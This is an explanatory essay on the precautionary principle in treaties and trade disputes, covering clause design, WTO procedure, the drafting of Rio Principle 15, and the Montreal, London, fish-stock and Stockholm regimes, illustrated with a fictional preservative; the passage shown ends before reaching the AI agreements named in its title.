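# The precautionary principle in trade disputes and treaties, and what its record means for AI agreements

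## What a precautionary clause says and how it can be challenged

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may, and sometimes must, act against a serious threat before scientists have settled how real it is. The idea took shape in German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread into international law. The legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer counted some 60 multilateral treaties that contain it, on subjects from air pollution to waste, in *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*. A precautionary clause is a treaty or statutory provision that puts the idea into law, either by ruling out scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action or by making it a ground for action.

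Lawyers distinguish precaution from prevention, which deals with known dangers. Gehring and Cordonier Segger (2003), in *Precaution in World Trade Law*, give the example of a 1990 convention on oil spills. Its text mentions precautionary measures, but the harm that spilled oil does to a coast is well known, so the convention is about prevention. Precaution applies when there is doubt, which may arise because a science is too young to explain a cause, because too many variables are at work to tell them apart, or because the data are missing or out of date. More research resolves some of these problems, but de Sadeleer warns that the uncertainty is sometimes intractable.

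### The four parts of a clause

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) reduces most versions of the principle that prescribe action to a single conditional: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. Anyone drafting such a rule must decide which hazards count, how much evidence is enough, which measures follow and how binding they are. For reading treaties, it helps to combine the measure and its binding force into one part, the response, and to add a part for qualifiers such as cost. A clause then has four parts: the harm that triggers it, the minimum evidence, the response and the qualifiers.

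Treaties differ widely on how serious the threatened harm must be for a precautionary clause to apply. The 1992 climate convention covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a phrase also found in Principle 15 of that year's Rio Declaration, the most quoted formulation of the principle. The OSPAR Convention, which protects the North-East Atlantic, sets a lower threshold and covers pollution that may endanger human health or harm marine life. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement has no harm threshold and requires states to be more cautious when their information is "uncertain, unreliable or inadequate".

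Many precautionary clauses do not specify how much evidence is enough to justify action. OSPAR parties must act on "reasonable grounds for concern", but Principle 15 only rules out a demand for full certainty. Sandin and colleagues found that most formulations leave the required evidence unspecified, and they name a Swedish chemicals law of 1985, which required a "reasonable scientific foundation", as a rare exception. Without a specified threshold, a challenger can argue that the evidence in a given case was too weak to count.

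A precautionary response can range from a research programme to a ban. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) describes how Richard Stewart classifies versions of the principle. In the mildest, regulators may act despite uncertainty. In stricter versions, they add a margin of safety or require the best available technology, and in the strictest, they prohibit an activity unless its proponents show that it carries no appreciable risk. Sunstein would match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence controls.

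Qualifiers in the treaties limit precautionary measures. Under the climate convention, measures should be cost-effective. The Cartagena Protocol, which covers trade in living organisms altered by modern biotechnology, requires an importing country that refuses a shipment to review its decision in light of new evidence if the exporting country asks.

### Permission, duty and burden of proof

Precautionary clauses with similar wording can have quite different effects. Suppose a country imports grain that exporters treat with tessolin, a fictional preservative. One feeding study found liver tumours in rats at high doses, and a second, equally careful study found none. Nobody has studied its effects in people. Toxicologists cannot explain how tessolin would cause a tumour or estimate the probability that it would. A more expensive substitute is available.

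If the clause only permits action, the government may ban tessolin but does not breach the clause by leaving it on sale. The clause helps the government defend a ban, because an exporter who objects cannot win merely by pointing out that the science is unsettled. De Sadeleer reads the Cartagena Protocol this way, as granting a right to take precautions without imposing a duty.

If the clause obliges action, a government that leaves tessolin on sale may itself be in breach. The dispute is then over whether the clause's thresholds are met, including whether tumours in rats amount to a serious threat and whether the substitute is cost-effective. Under the test in *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter of a Utrecht University thesis, a state has the right to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern about significant harm, and must act when the harm is also serious or irreversible. The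 chapter presents this test as general international law, which is a strong claim.

A clause can also shift the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If two studies of tessolin conflict, the preservative stays off the market when its maker has to show that it is safe, but stays on sale when the regulator has to show that it is harmful. The Wingspread statement of 1998, drawn up by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, puts the burden on the proponent of an activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a common misconception that the proponent must then prove absolute safety. The proponent has to meet a lower threshold, and the real dispute is over where that threshold lies.

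The burden of proof also affects who does the research. Firms have a reason to pay for more studies if they must show that a product is safe, and a reason to avoid research if they may sell the product until someone proves harm. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, cites American drug approval as a working example of requiring firms to show safety. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. Sachs blames that requirement for crippling chemical regulation in the United States. Congress amended the act in 2016.

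Rio's formula, that lack of full certainty is no reason for postponing measures, is hard to place among these jobs. *Third Leg of the Tripod* treats it as an obligation to act, arguing that a ban on delay presupposes that action is due. Sandin and colleagues treat it as a rule about which arguments are admissible, and say it prescribes no action. Their reading fits the words better. A government that leaves tessolin on sale because the substitute costs too much has not used uncertainty as its reason for delay, and the Utrecht chapter itself notes that the wording may seem to still allow social and economic reasons for delay.

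### Does precaution forbid everything?

The main philosophical objection, from Sunstein (2002) in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance. This version requires the government to regulate any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Every option carries some possible risk, so this version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on tessolin, for example, might let toxic mould into the grain. In Sunstein's own examples, slow drug approval keeps both bad and good medicines from patients, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

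Regulation may even cause deaths through its expense, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. Cutting the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case, the old limit might kill more than 100 people a year. But on one low-end estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one extra death, so the new limit would cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Other estimates put the figure at $15 million or $50 million per death, and Sunstein endorses none of them. His argument requires only that such deaths are possible, because a principle that forbids every possible risk of death would then forbid both limits.

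The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objection an attack on a straw man. The objection assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most formulations contradict the first assumption because they refer to severe dangers. Sandin and colleagues discuss a hypothetical food additive with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>, and answer that a precautionary rule can include a cut-off below which regulators ignore a risk. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle is usable only if it does not also advise against the precaution it recommends. Requiring cost-effective measures also helps, because a regulator in the arsenic case would then have to compare the $200 million cost with the benefits, as Sunstein wants.

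Sunstein accepts weak versions as "unobjectionable and important" and counts Rio and the climate convention among them, so the objection does not apply to some of the most influential treaty language. He thinks the Cartagena Protocol adopts a strong version, but if de Sadeleer is right that it only grants a right to refuse imports, it cannot paralyse anyone. Sachs argues that even shifting the burden of proof does not lead to paralysis, since a law can let the proponent win by showing that an activity's benefits outweigh its costs.

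Weak versions face the opposite criticism, that they are truisms. Sunstein partly answers it by citing a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nothing costly should be done about global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. Because some people accept that argument, a rule against it has some use.

Part of the objection still holds, because thresholds do not help when the dangers on both sides are serious, as with nuclear power and coal. A clause that covers only one subject, such as the sea, avoids contradicting itself by ignoring other risks, which is the narrow view that Sunstein criticises. Lawyers can still apply the clause, but the government has to compare the dangers in some other way.

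### Whom a clause binds

Governments have argued over whether to call precaution a "principle" or an "approach". American policymakers, among others, prefer "approach" because "principle" suggests a binding rule, while the European institutions prefer "principle". De Sadeleer considers this "a semantic squabble", and the wording of international texts supports this view. The 1991 Bamako Convention on waste in Africa uses both terms in the same provision. Sandin and colleagues noticed that the Rio Declaration uses "approach" in English but the word for "principle" in Swedish.

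Where the words appear in a treaty matters more. The preamble is the introduction, where the parties state their reasons and aims. It creates no obligations, though lawyers use it to interpret the rest of the treaty. The numbered articles that follow are the operative text, which is binding. The precautionary language of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity is in the preamble. A government that had banned tessolin under a treaty of that kind could cite the preamble to support its reading of an ambiguous article, but could not justify the ban with the preamble alone.

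Even an operative article binds only the states that have joined the treaty, because a treaty draws its force from their consent. If the grain exporter never joined, the importer cannot invoke the clause against it. Customary international law is the main way around this limit. It consists of rules that states generally follow, believing that the law requires it, and it binds every state except those that objected persistently from the start. Whether precaution has become such a rule is disputed. De Sadeleer thought it might have, at least in some regions, but conceded that no international court had yet said so.

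### How a trade dispute runs

The exporting country would normally take its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose member governments make trade rules and settle disputes over them. The rules for a preservative in food are in the Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement lets each government choose its "appropriate level of protection", the amount of risk it will tolerate, which may be zero, but requires it to base its restrictions on a risk assessment.

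Only governments can bring a complaint, so tessolin's maker has to persuade its own government to act. That government first asks for consultations. If 60 days of talks fail, it can request a panel, normally of three people. The panel hears both sides, may consult scientists and writes a report. Its job is to decide whether the importing government has kept to the agreements, not to decide for itself whether tessolin causes cancer. Either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has not functioned since December 2019. The final report goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, which consists of all members and adopts the report unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

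The ban stays in force after a ruling against it is adopted. The losing government gets a reasonable period to comply, with 15 months as the usual guideline, and may repeal the ban, amend it or give it a better scientific basis. If the two sides disagree about whether the new version complies, a panel can examine that too. If the government does not comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods up to the value of the trade the winner is losing. The loser pays nothing for past harm, and it can keep the ban if it is willing to accept the tariffs.

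### A risk assessment and proof of harm

A challenger can demand a risk assessment or proof of harm, and the two are easy to confuse. A risk assessment is a documented evaluation of what harm could occur, by what route and how likely or possible it is. Proof of harm means showing that the substance does injure people. Nobody can prove that tessolin does, but the importing government can still assess its risk. Its scientists can trace how residues get into bread, estimate how much people eat, set out both rat studies and conclude that tumours are possible but their probability is unknown.

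A government can answer a demand for proof by citing a precautionary clause, because the clause is meant to let governments act without proof. The clause is a much weaker defence against a demand for a risk assessment. Gehring and Cordonier Segger argue that precaution should be part of risk assessment, because every assessment looks ahead and so contains some uncertainty. Their argument gives little help to a government that skips the assessment because the science is uncertain.

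The line between requiring a risk assessment and requiring proof can move, however. De Sadeleer describes WTO law as requiring "clear scientific evidence resulting from a risk assessment", which comes close to merging the two. A challenger can also bring them closer by insisting that the assessment address tessolin in grain rather than related chemicals, that it give a numerical probability, and that its findings justify a complete ban. The more of these requirements a tribunal accepts, the closer the assessment comes to proof.

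Under an exception in the SPS Agreement, a government may adopt a provisional measure when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate assessment. This is a restriction that the government must review as it seeks more evidence. Uncertainty alone does not meet the condition. Two careful studies of tessolin that contradict each other might be enough for an assessment, and the government could not then use the exception, however much doubt remained.

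## From German clean-air law to the Rio Declaration, 1970s to 1992

### Precaution in German law

The German word for precaution, *Vorsorge*, also means foresight or providing for the future. Precaution became a legal duty in 1974 under the Federal Immission Control Act, West Germany's clean-air law. Section 5 of the act requires operators of plants that need a permit to take precautions against harmful environmental effects, according to the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency. Because the same section separately forbids these plants to cause such effects, the duty of precaution had to require something more. Mainly, it requires operators to limit their emissions as far as the state of the art in pollution control allows.

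Suppose the factory that makes tessolin, the fictional grain preservative, releases traces of it into the air. Officials can enforce the ban on harmful effects only if they have grounds for believing that the factory's emissions injure someone or something nearby. The precautionary duty lets them require a modern filter without tracing any injury to that factory. This difference matters most when pollution comes from many chimneys and travels far. In the early 1980s German forests were dying and scientists disagreed about the cause, but the government still set sulphur limits in 1983 that forced large power stations to clean their exhaust gases.

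The policy behind such rules became known as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or precautionary principle. A council of government experts made it central to a 1980 report on the North Sea, according to Gehring and Cordonier Segger. Eyres (2020), in *How coronavirus has led to the return of the precautionary principle*, dates its formal introduction to a report the government sent to parliament in 1984. The idea had already appeared in English documents in 1982, according to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*. A history by Japan's Ministry of the Environment also lists Swedish chemicals policy of 1969 and 1973 among the principle's European roots.

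The German rules gave firms new duties and officials new powers. *The History of Precaution* (Morag-Levine, 2014) connects these powers with an old difference between legal traditions. Courts in continental Europe have tended to let officials decide which uncertain risks justify a restriction, while in the common-law tradition of Britain and the United States judges have the final say. Morag-Levine argues that the common-law tradition helps explain American resistance to the precautionary principle. The political scientist David Vogel disagrees, because the United States was stricter than Europe about many environmental and health risks in the 1970s and early 1980s, and a constant tradition cannot explain why that later changed. But Vogel measures how strict the rules are, while Morag-Levine is asking who has the authority to make them, and a country can regulate strictly and still object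 to giving officials that much discretion.

### Early international texts, 1982 to 1991

The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, went much further than German law. Under the charter, anyone proposing an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If the potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Scientists seldom fully understand an activity's effects, so a literal reading would stop many projects. The charter is not binding, however, and 111 governments voted for it, with only the United States against.

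Ministers from North Sea countries adopted a narrower rule in London in November 1987. They accepted that a precautionary approach might require controls on the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They also agreed to reduce emissions of these substances at source, using the best available technology, much as German law required of factories.

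Many rivers carry chemicals into the North Sea, and it may be impossible to trace a decline in fish to any one chemical. The ministers in London therefore made the duty depend largely on the substance itself, and singled out chemicals that are toxic, persist in the environment and tend to build up in living things. A laboratory can test a chemical for all of these properties, so regulators would still need evidence, but they could get it without first working out what had happened at sea.

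In May 1990 ministers from Europe and North America met in Bergen, Norway, and extended the idea from marine pollution to environmental policy as a whole. Their declaration contains most of the later Rio formula. It says that where "serious or irreversible damage" threatens, governments should not cite incomplete scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures. The wider scope made the rule vaguer, because the ministers no longer named a class of substances or a technology and required only "measures to prevent environmental degradation", which could cover almost any action.

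African governments chose firmer language in the Bamako Convention of January 1991, which bans imports of hazardous waste into Africa. Its parties must strive to prevent the release of substances that may cause harm "without waiting for scientific proof regarding such harm". The harm does not have to be serious. The convention also calls for clean production methods in place of the usual permissible emissions approach, which assumes that the environment can safely absorb some pollution. The verb "strive" weakens the duty to prevent releases, since a party that tries and fails may have met it.

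### Who wanted each phrase of Principle 15

Governments negotiated the Rio Declaration in New York in March and early April 1992, two months before the summit in Rio de Janeiro. The United Nations' *Adoption of the Report of the Working Group* (1992) reproduces the competing drafts, so readers can see where most of Principle 15 came from, but they cannot tell from the drafts why the final negotiators preferred one phrase to another.

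The developing countries in the Group of 77 negotiated together with China. Their first draft, dated 5 March 1992, had 18 principles, none of them on precaution. Two weeks later, the United Nations circulated a revised draft, *Principles on General Rights and Obligations* (1992), which included a detailed principle on precaution. Chee (2012), in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, reports that the revised draft included some proposals from richer countries and became the basis for the negotiations. Chee observed the group's meetings and interviewed its lead negotiator.

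"Precautionary approach" follows the wording of the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, which proposed "precautionary and preventive approaches". The European Community and Australia used "precautionary principle" as a heading. The Group of 77 avoided the choice by writing "precautionary measures". The United States had taken part in the Bergen conference, whose declaration used "principle", so its preference for "approach" in 1992 was a step back from wording it had already accepted. According to Chee, the United States and the Nordic countries also pressed for preventive measures, but the other delegations did not support them.

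The phrase "serious or irreversible damage" came from Bergen through the drafts of the European Community, Australia and the Group of 77. The American and Nordic drafts had no such threshold and would have applied to any environmental degradation, so in this respect the American text was broader than the European one. Because the phrase uses "or", damage doesn't have to be both serious and irreversible. An oil spill that a coast recovers from in ten years can qualify as serious, and on a literal reading the permanent loss of a minor species can qualify as irreversible.

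Every delegation that addressed scientific uncertainty agreed that lack of full certainty was a poor reason for delay, but their wording differed. The American and Nordic drafts provided that it should not be a reason "in itself", which would have let a government count uncertainty as one reason among several. Principle 15 omits that qualifier and uses the European Community's "shall not", where most of the other drafts had "should not". On paper, this wording is the strictest part of the formula, although the declaration is not binding.

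Of these drafts, only the Group of 77's revised text contained "cost-effective". The United States had written "effective". Attention to cost and the precautionary approach therefore came from different camps in these drafts, although some later commentators have treated attention to cost as one thing that distinguishes a precautionary approach from a precautionary principle. The developing countries seem to have taken "cost-effective" from the 1990 ministerial declaration of the Second World Climate Conference, since their draft repeats several of its lines almost word for word. Cost-effectiveness means reaching a given goal as cheaply as possible. This is a weaker condition than requiring benefits to exceed costs, because the cheapest way to reach a goal may still cost more than the goal is worth.

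The phrase "according to their capabilities" also came from the Group of 77. Chee recounts that the group feared rich countries would use environmental rules to restrict its members' growth and trade. The phrase allows a poor country to argue that it lacks the laboratories or money to do more, which a rich country can hardly claim, so the standard varies with wealth. The final text left out another sentence from the group's draft, on taking account of different socio-economic contexts.

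The last stage was quick. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 25 March 1992* (1992) did not list precaution among the subjects close to agreement. A week later Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the preparatory talks, took a drafting group of 16 people through the text, and some delegates complained of haste, according to the Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 April 1992* (1992). By the end of that day only two principles were still in dispute, neither of them precaution. At Rio the United States recorded formal reservations about the declaration. The Bulletin lists four principles that the United States singled out, on development, shared responsibility, trade and occupied territories. The United States evidently had no serious objection to Principle 15 as it stood.

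### The other texts of 1992

Four treaties from 1992 contain precautionary language, but their requirements differ. The Maastricht Treaty, which member states signed in February, added the precautionary principle to the European Community's environmental policy. The Single European Act of 1987 had referred only to preventive action. Maastricht does not define the principle, which left EU courts to develop a definition later. It requires the Community to take account of scientific data and of the costs and benefits of acting or not acting.

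Article 3.3 of the climate convention, which governments adopted in May, is the provision most similar to Principle 15. Under it, parties should take precautionary measures against climate change. It keeps the developing countries' sentence on socio-economic contexts and defines cost-effectiveness as securing global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". Although the convention is a binding treaty, Article 3.3 uses "should", which is weaker than the "shall" in the non-binding Rio Declaration.

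The biodiversity convention, also from May, sets a lower threshold and does not mention cost. A threat of "significant reduction or loss of biological diversity" is enough, and the loss need not be irreversible. But this wording appears only in the preamble. The OSPAR Convention on the North-East Atlantic followed in September and has the most demanding wording of the four. Its parties "shall apply" the precautionary principle by taking preventive measures when they have reasonable grounds for concern, even without conclusive evidence that a discharge causes the harm.

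The table compares the texts on the four parts of a clause.

| Text | Harm that triggers it | Minimum evidence | Response | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German clean-air law, 1974 | Harmful environmental effects | Not specified | State-of-the-art limits on emissions | Covers only plants that need a permit |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Significant risk to nature | Risk must be likely | Do not proceed if effects are not fully understood | None |
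| London declaration, 1987 | Damage to the North Sea from dangerous substances | Reason to assume that harm is likely, in the main case | Cuts at source with the best available technology | Covers only toxic, persistent substances that build up in living things |
| Bergen declaration, 1990 | Serious or irreversible damage | Not specified | Unspecified measures, without delay for lack of full certainty | None |
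| Bamako Convention, 1991 | Any harm to people or the environment | Substance may cause harm | Prevent its release; use clean production | Parties must only "strive" |
| Maastricht Treaty, 1992 | Not specified | Not specified | Base environmental policy on the principle | Scientific data, costs and benefits, regional differences |
| Climate convention, Article 3.3, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Not specified | Unspecified precautionary measures | Cost-effectiveness, socio-economic contexts |
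| Biodiversity convention, preamble, 1992 | Significant loss of biological diversity | Not specified | Unspecified measures, without delay for lack of full certainty | None |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Not specified | Unspecified measures, without delay for lack of full certainty | Cost-effectiveness, capabilities |
| OSPAR Convention, 1992 | Hazards to health, marine life or other uses of the sea | Reasonable grounds for concern | Preventive measures | None in the clause |

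The texts that specify a technology or a standard of evidence mostly deal with pollution, and the most specific of them come from one country or a small group of neighbours. Governments that wanted a rule for every environmental problem, or for nearly every country, usually specified neither. The World Charter is an exception, but its terms were so demanding that few governments can have expected to follow them.

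### What the Rio formula leaves open

GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* describes Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* as the first global codification of the precautionary approach. This is true only of the milder idea that uncertainty does not excuse delay, because the World Charter for Nature was earlier and stricter. The milder idea was easier to accept because it leaves governments so much discretion.

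Suppose the tessolin factory also discharges waste into a river. Fish downstream are dying, and one laboratory study suggests that tessolin may be killing them. Under Principle 15, the environment ministry should not postpone installing a cost-effective filter merely because the study leaves some doubt. But the principle does not specify how strong the evidence must be. The phrase "lack of full scientific certainty" covers both a guess and a conclusion that nearly all scientists accept. The principle also requires a "threat", but one government may find a threat in a single study while another waits for five.

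The formula also does not assign the burden of proof. The World Charter placed it on the proponent of an activity, but Rio has no similar provision. If the factory's owner challenges an order to install the filter, Principle 15 does not settle whether the owner must show that the discharge is safe or the ministry must show that it is dangerous. The ministry will probably have to show at least that a threat exists, because the principle does not apply without one.

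Principle 15 also doesn't specify which measure to take. The ministry could require a filter, limit production or close the factory. A research programme alone would be hard to defend, since the measures must "prevent environmental degradation". Cost-effectiveness narrows the choice only after someone has decided how clean the river should be. If the goal is to cut the discharge by half, a cheap filter may be best. If the goal is no discharge at all, closing the factory may be the only measure that works, which makes it cost-effective by default. The declaration leaves that goal to each government, so one country could require a filter and another could close the factory, and both would be following Principle 15.

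## Treaties that turned precaution into procedures, 1987 to 2026

Principle 15 leaves each government to decide how much evidence is enough to act on and which measure to take. Several treaties settle these matters in advance, with lists of substances, numerical limits and expert committees. They also specify what happens when governments fail to agree, and these rules have often mattered more than the treaties' precautionary wording.

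### The Montreal Protocol's cuts

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole.

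The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) mentions precaution only in its preamble. Its operative articles mostly set quantities and dates. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. They also had to freeze production and consumption of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1993. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years.

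The limits apply to groups of chemicals, and consumption is defined as production plus imports minus exports. For each group, a government multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (how much ozone a tonne destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11) and adds up the results. CFC-11 has a potential of 1.0 and CFC-115 has a potential of 0.6, so cutting 60 tonnes of CFC-11 counts as much as cutting 100 tonnes of CFC-115. This let each country start with whichever chemicals were easiest to replace.

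Halving CFC use looked expensive in 1987. American equipment worth more than $128 billion relied on CFCs, and industries argued that no acceptable substitutes existed, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). But DuPont, the main American producer, had announced in October 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Many firms later switched faster and more cheaply than anyone had predicted.

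### How the cuts grew

At least every four years, the parties must assess the control measures with help from expert panels on the science, environmental effects, available technology and economics. Based on these assessments, they can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The new limits, called adjustments, take effect about six months after notification and bind every party, including any that voted against them.

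Adjustments take effect without the long wait for national ratifications. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties agreed to end CFC production and consumption in industrialised countries by the start of 1996, except for essential uses. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that these adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993. Adding a new chemical has generally required an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

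The OECD study reports a projection by Dutch and American researchers that suggests how much the later changes mattered. Skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without any restrictions and double under the original protocol. With the changes made up to 1992, they would peak around 2060 at about 10 per cent above the existing level.

The evidence was much stronger by the time of those later cuts. The preamble now calls ozone depletion a "scientifically established problem", so most of the phase-out was prevention, meaning action against a known danger. The precautionary step was the smaller one taken in 1987. The Montreal Protocol therefore shows that governments can start with a moderate restriction and tighten it as evidence accumulates. It is weaker evidence that they will accept a near-total ban while the science is unsettled.

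The Montreal Protocol's limits stay in force unless the parties change them, and a country that wants to keep using a banned chemical has to persuade the others that the use is essential. By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol.

Enforcement has been less successful. Smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of banned chemicals a year in the 1990s, often by labelling new CFCs as recycled. Russia missed its deadline in 1996. Governments report their own production, and their figures do not always match measurements of the air. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed one such gap, for the greenhouse gas HFC-23, and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures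 against illegal trade.

### Trade with countries outside the protocol

A factory could have avoided the cuts by moving to a country that had not joined. The protocol therefore required parties to ban CFC and halon imports from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also banned imports of some products that contained these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, including many electronics. They dropped the idea in 1993 because detecting the traces would be too expensive or impossible.

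The bans gave countries a reason to join. South Korea was expanding its CFC production, but it exported $13.5 billion in electronics in 1989, and the threat to those exports helped persuade it to join in 1992. The OECD study also credits other incentives, such as the ten-year delay and help with new technology. India and China held out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs through a special fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over.

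These trade bans appear to conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which predates the WTO and is now its main agreement on goods. The GATT normally forbids import bans and discrimination between member countries. It has exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health and for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources, but a government may not apply such measures in an arbitrary or unjustifiable way.

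The negotiators examined this problem in advance. According to UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues*, they provisionally concluded that the health exception would cover the restrictions, and possibly the conservation exception too. Several experts thought there would be no discrimination if non-parties that obeyed the limits could keep trading. The protocol does exempt a non-party from the restrictions if it supplies data and the parties decide that it fully complies, so the restrictions depend on a country's conduct as well as its membership.

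No government has challenged these restrictions in the GATT or the WTO, so nobody knows whether a tribunal would have accepted the negotiators' reasoning. The lack of a challenge does not show that the restrictions are lawful, because there has been hardly anyone to complain. By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside the protocol, none of them a significant producer or consumer, and today it has 198 parties.

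In 2033, parties must stop trading hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) with countries that have not accepted limits on them, and a new group of potential complainants may appear. HFCs replaced many CFCs and do not deplete ozone, but they warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 parties had ratified the 2016 amendment that controls HFCs and 23 had not.

### The London Protocol's reversed list

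The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea listed the materials that ships could not dump and allowed anything else with a permit. The 1996 London Protocol, which replaces the convention for countries that join it, instead requires them to prohibit all dumping except of materials it lists. The protocol came into force in March 2006, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping*.

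The original list, reproduced in the IEA Database Project's *London Dumping Protocol* (1996), has seven entries:

- dredged material
- sewage sludge
- fish waste
- vessels, platforms and other structures
- inert geological material
- natural organic material
- bulky items, mainly of iron, steel and concrete, from places such as small islands that have no other way to dispose of them

Listing a waste only allows an operator to apply for a permit to dump it. The applicant must show that it has considered reusing, recycling or treating the waste, and the national authority must refuse the permit if any of these can be done without undue risk or disproportionate cost. The authority also needs a prediction of the effects on the sea and a plan for monitoring them. If a waste's contents are too poorly known to assess it properly, "that waste shall not be dumped".

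Suppose the tessolin factory wants to dump its chemical waste at sea. Under the 1972 convention, officials would have had to check whether tessolin belonged to a restricted class, but under the protocol they must refuse because industrial chemicals are not on the list of wastes that may be dumped. They don't need evidence that tessolin harms fish, and more doubt about its effects makes dumping harder to justify. The ban has a large gap because it covers disposal from ships, aircraft and platforms but not from a pipe that runs into a river.

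The parties can change the list by a two-thirds vote, based on scientific or technical considerations. A change binds each party after 100 days unless that party objects in time. The parties added carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed in 2006 and removed sewage sludge in 2022. If they can't agree, the existing list stays in place, so anyone who wants to dump a new kind of waste has to win the vote.

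The protocol also contains a general precautionary clause. Parties must take preventive measures when they have "reason to believe" that waste is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence of cause and effect. But when a state joins, it may declare that disputes over this clause can go to arbitration only with its consent, an option it does not have for disputes over the list. The negotiators were evidently more willing to let arbitrators decide whether a material was on the list than whether a government had been cautious enough.

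### Limits on fishing

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement relies on limits that adjust for uncertainty, because a ban is seldom acceptable for a fishery that already feeds and employs people. It covers fish that migrate over long distances or live on both sides of the boundary between national waters and the high seas. Article 6 requires states to set reference points for each stock, decide in advance what to do if the stock passes one, and act "without delay" if it does.

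A limit reference point marks the edge of safe fishing, and a target reference point marks what managers aim for. Annex II of the agreement requires the risk of crossing the limit to be "very low". If data are poor, states must still set provisional reference points, which they can base on a similar, better-known stock.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises governments on North Atlantic fisheries, turns uncertainty into a safety margin. It estimates the weight of adult fish below which a stock may fail to reproduce normally, B<sub>lim</sub>, and calculates a higher warning level:

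B<sub>pa</sub> = B<sub>lim</sub> × e<sup>1.645σ</sup>

Here σ measures the error in the stock estimate on a logarithmic scale. The factor 1.645 leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the true stock is below the limit when the estimate equals the warning level. If the limit is 100,000 tonnes, the warning level is about 139,000 tonnes when σ is 0.2 and about 193,000 tonnes when surveys are less precise and σ is 0.4. Better data can allow more fishing, which gives fishing countries a reason to pay for research.

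But scientists only advise on catches, and governments can set higher limits. The countries that fish North-East Atlantic mackerel have disagreed for years about their shares, and many have set their own quotas, which together exceeded the scientific advice. For 2026 ICES advised a catch of no more than about 174,000 tonnes. In December 2025 Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of about 299,000 tonnes, which was roughly half the level advised for 2025 but about 70 per cent above the advice for 2026.

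The countries had enough evidence to act, including reference points and a recent assessment. But a smaller catch would have cost each fleet money at once, and no country could be sure the others would hold back. Under the Montreal Protocol, a majority can impose a cut on a reluctant party, but no majority could do that to a mackerel fleet in its own national waters.

### From proposal to ban under the Stockholm Convention

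The Stockholm Convention of 2001 controls persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down slowly, accumulate in living things and travel long distances. Any party can propose adding a chemical. A review committee of 31 government-appointed experts checks the chemical against numerical criteria. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if half of it remains in water after two months or in soil after six, although the committee may accept other evidence. The proposal must also include evidence of harm or potential harm.

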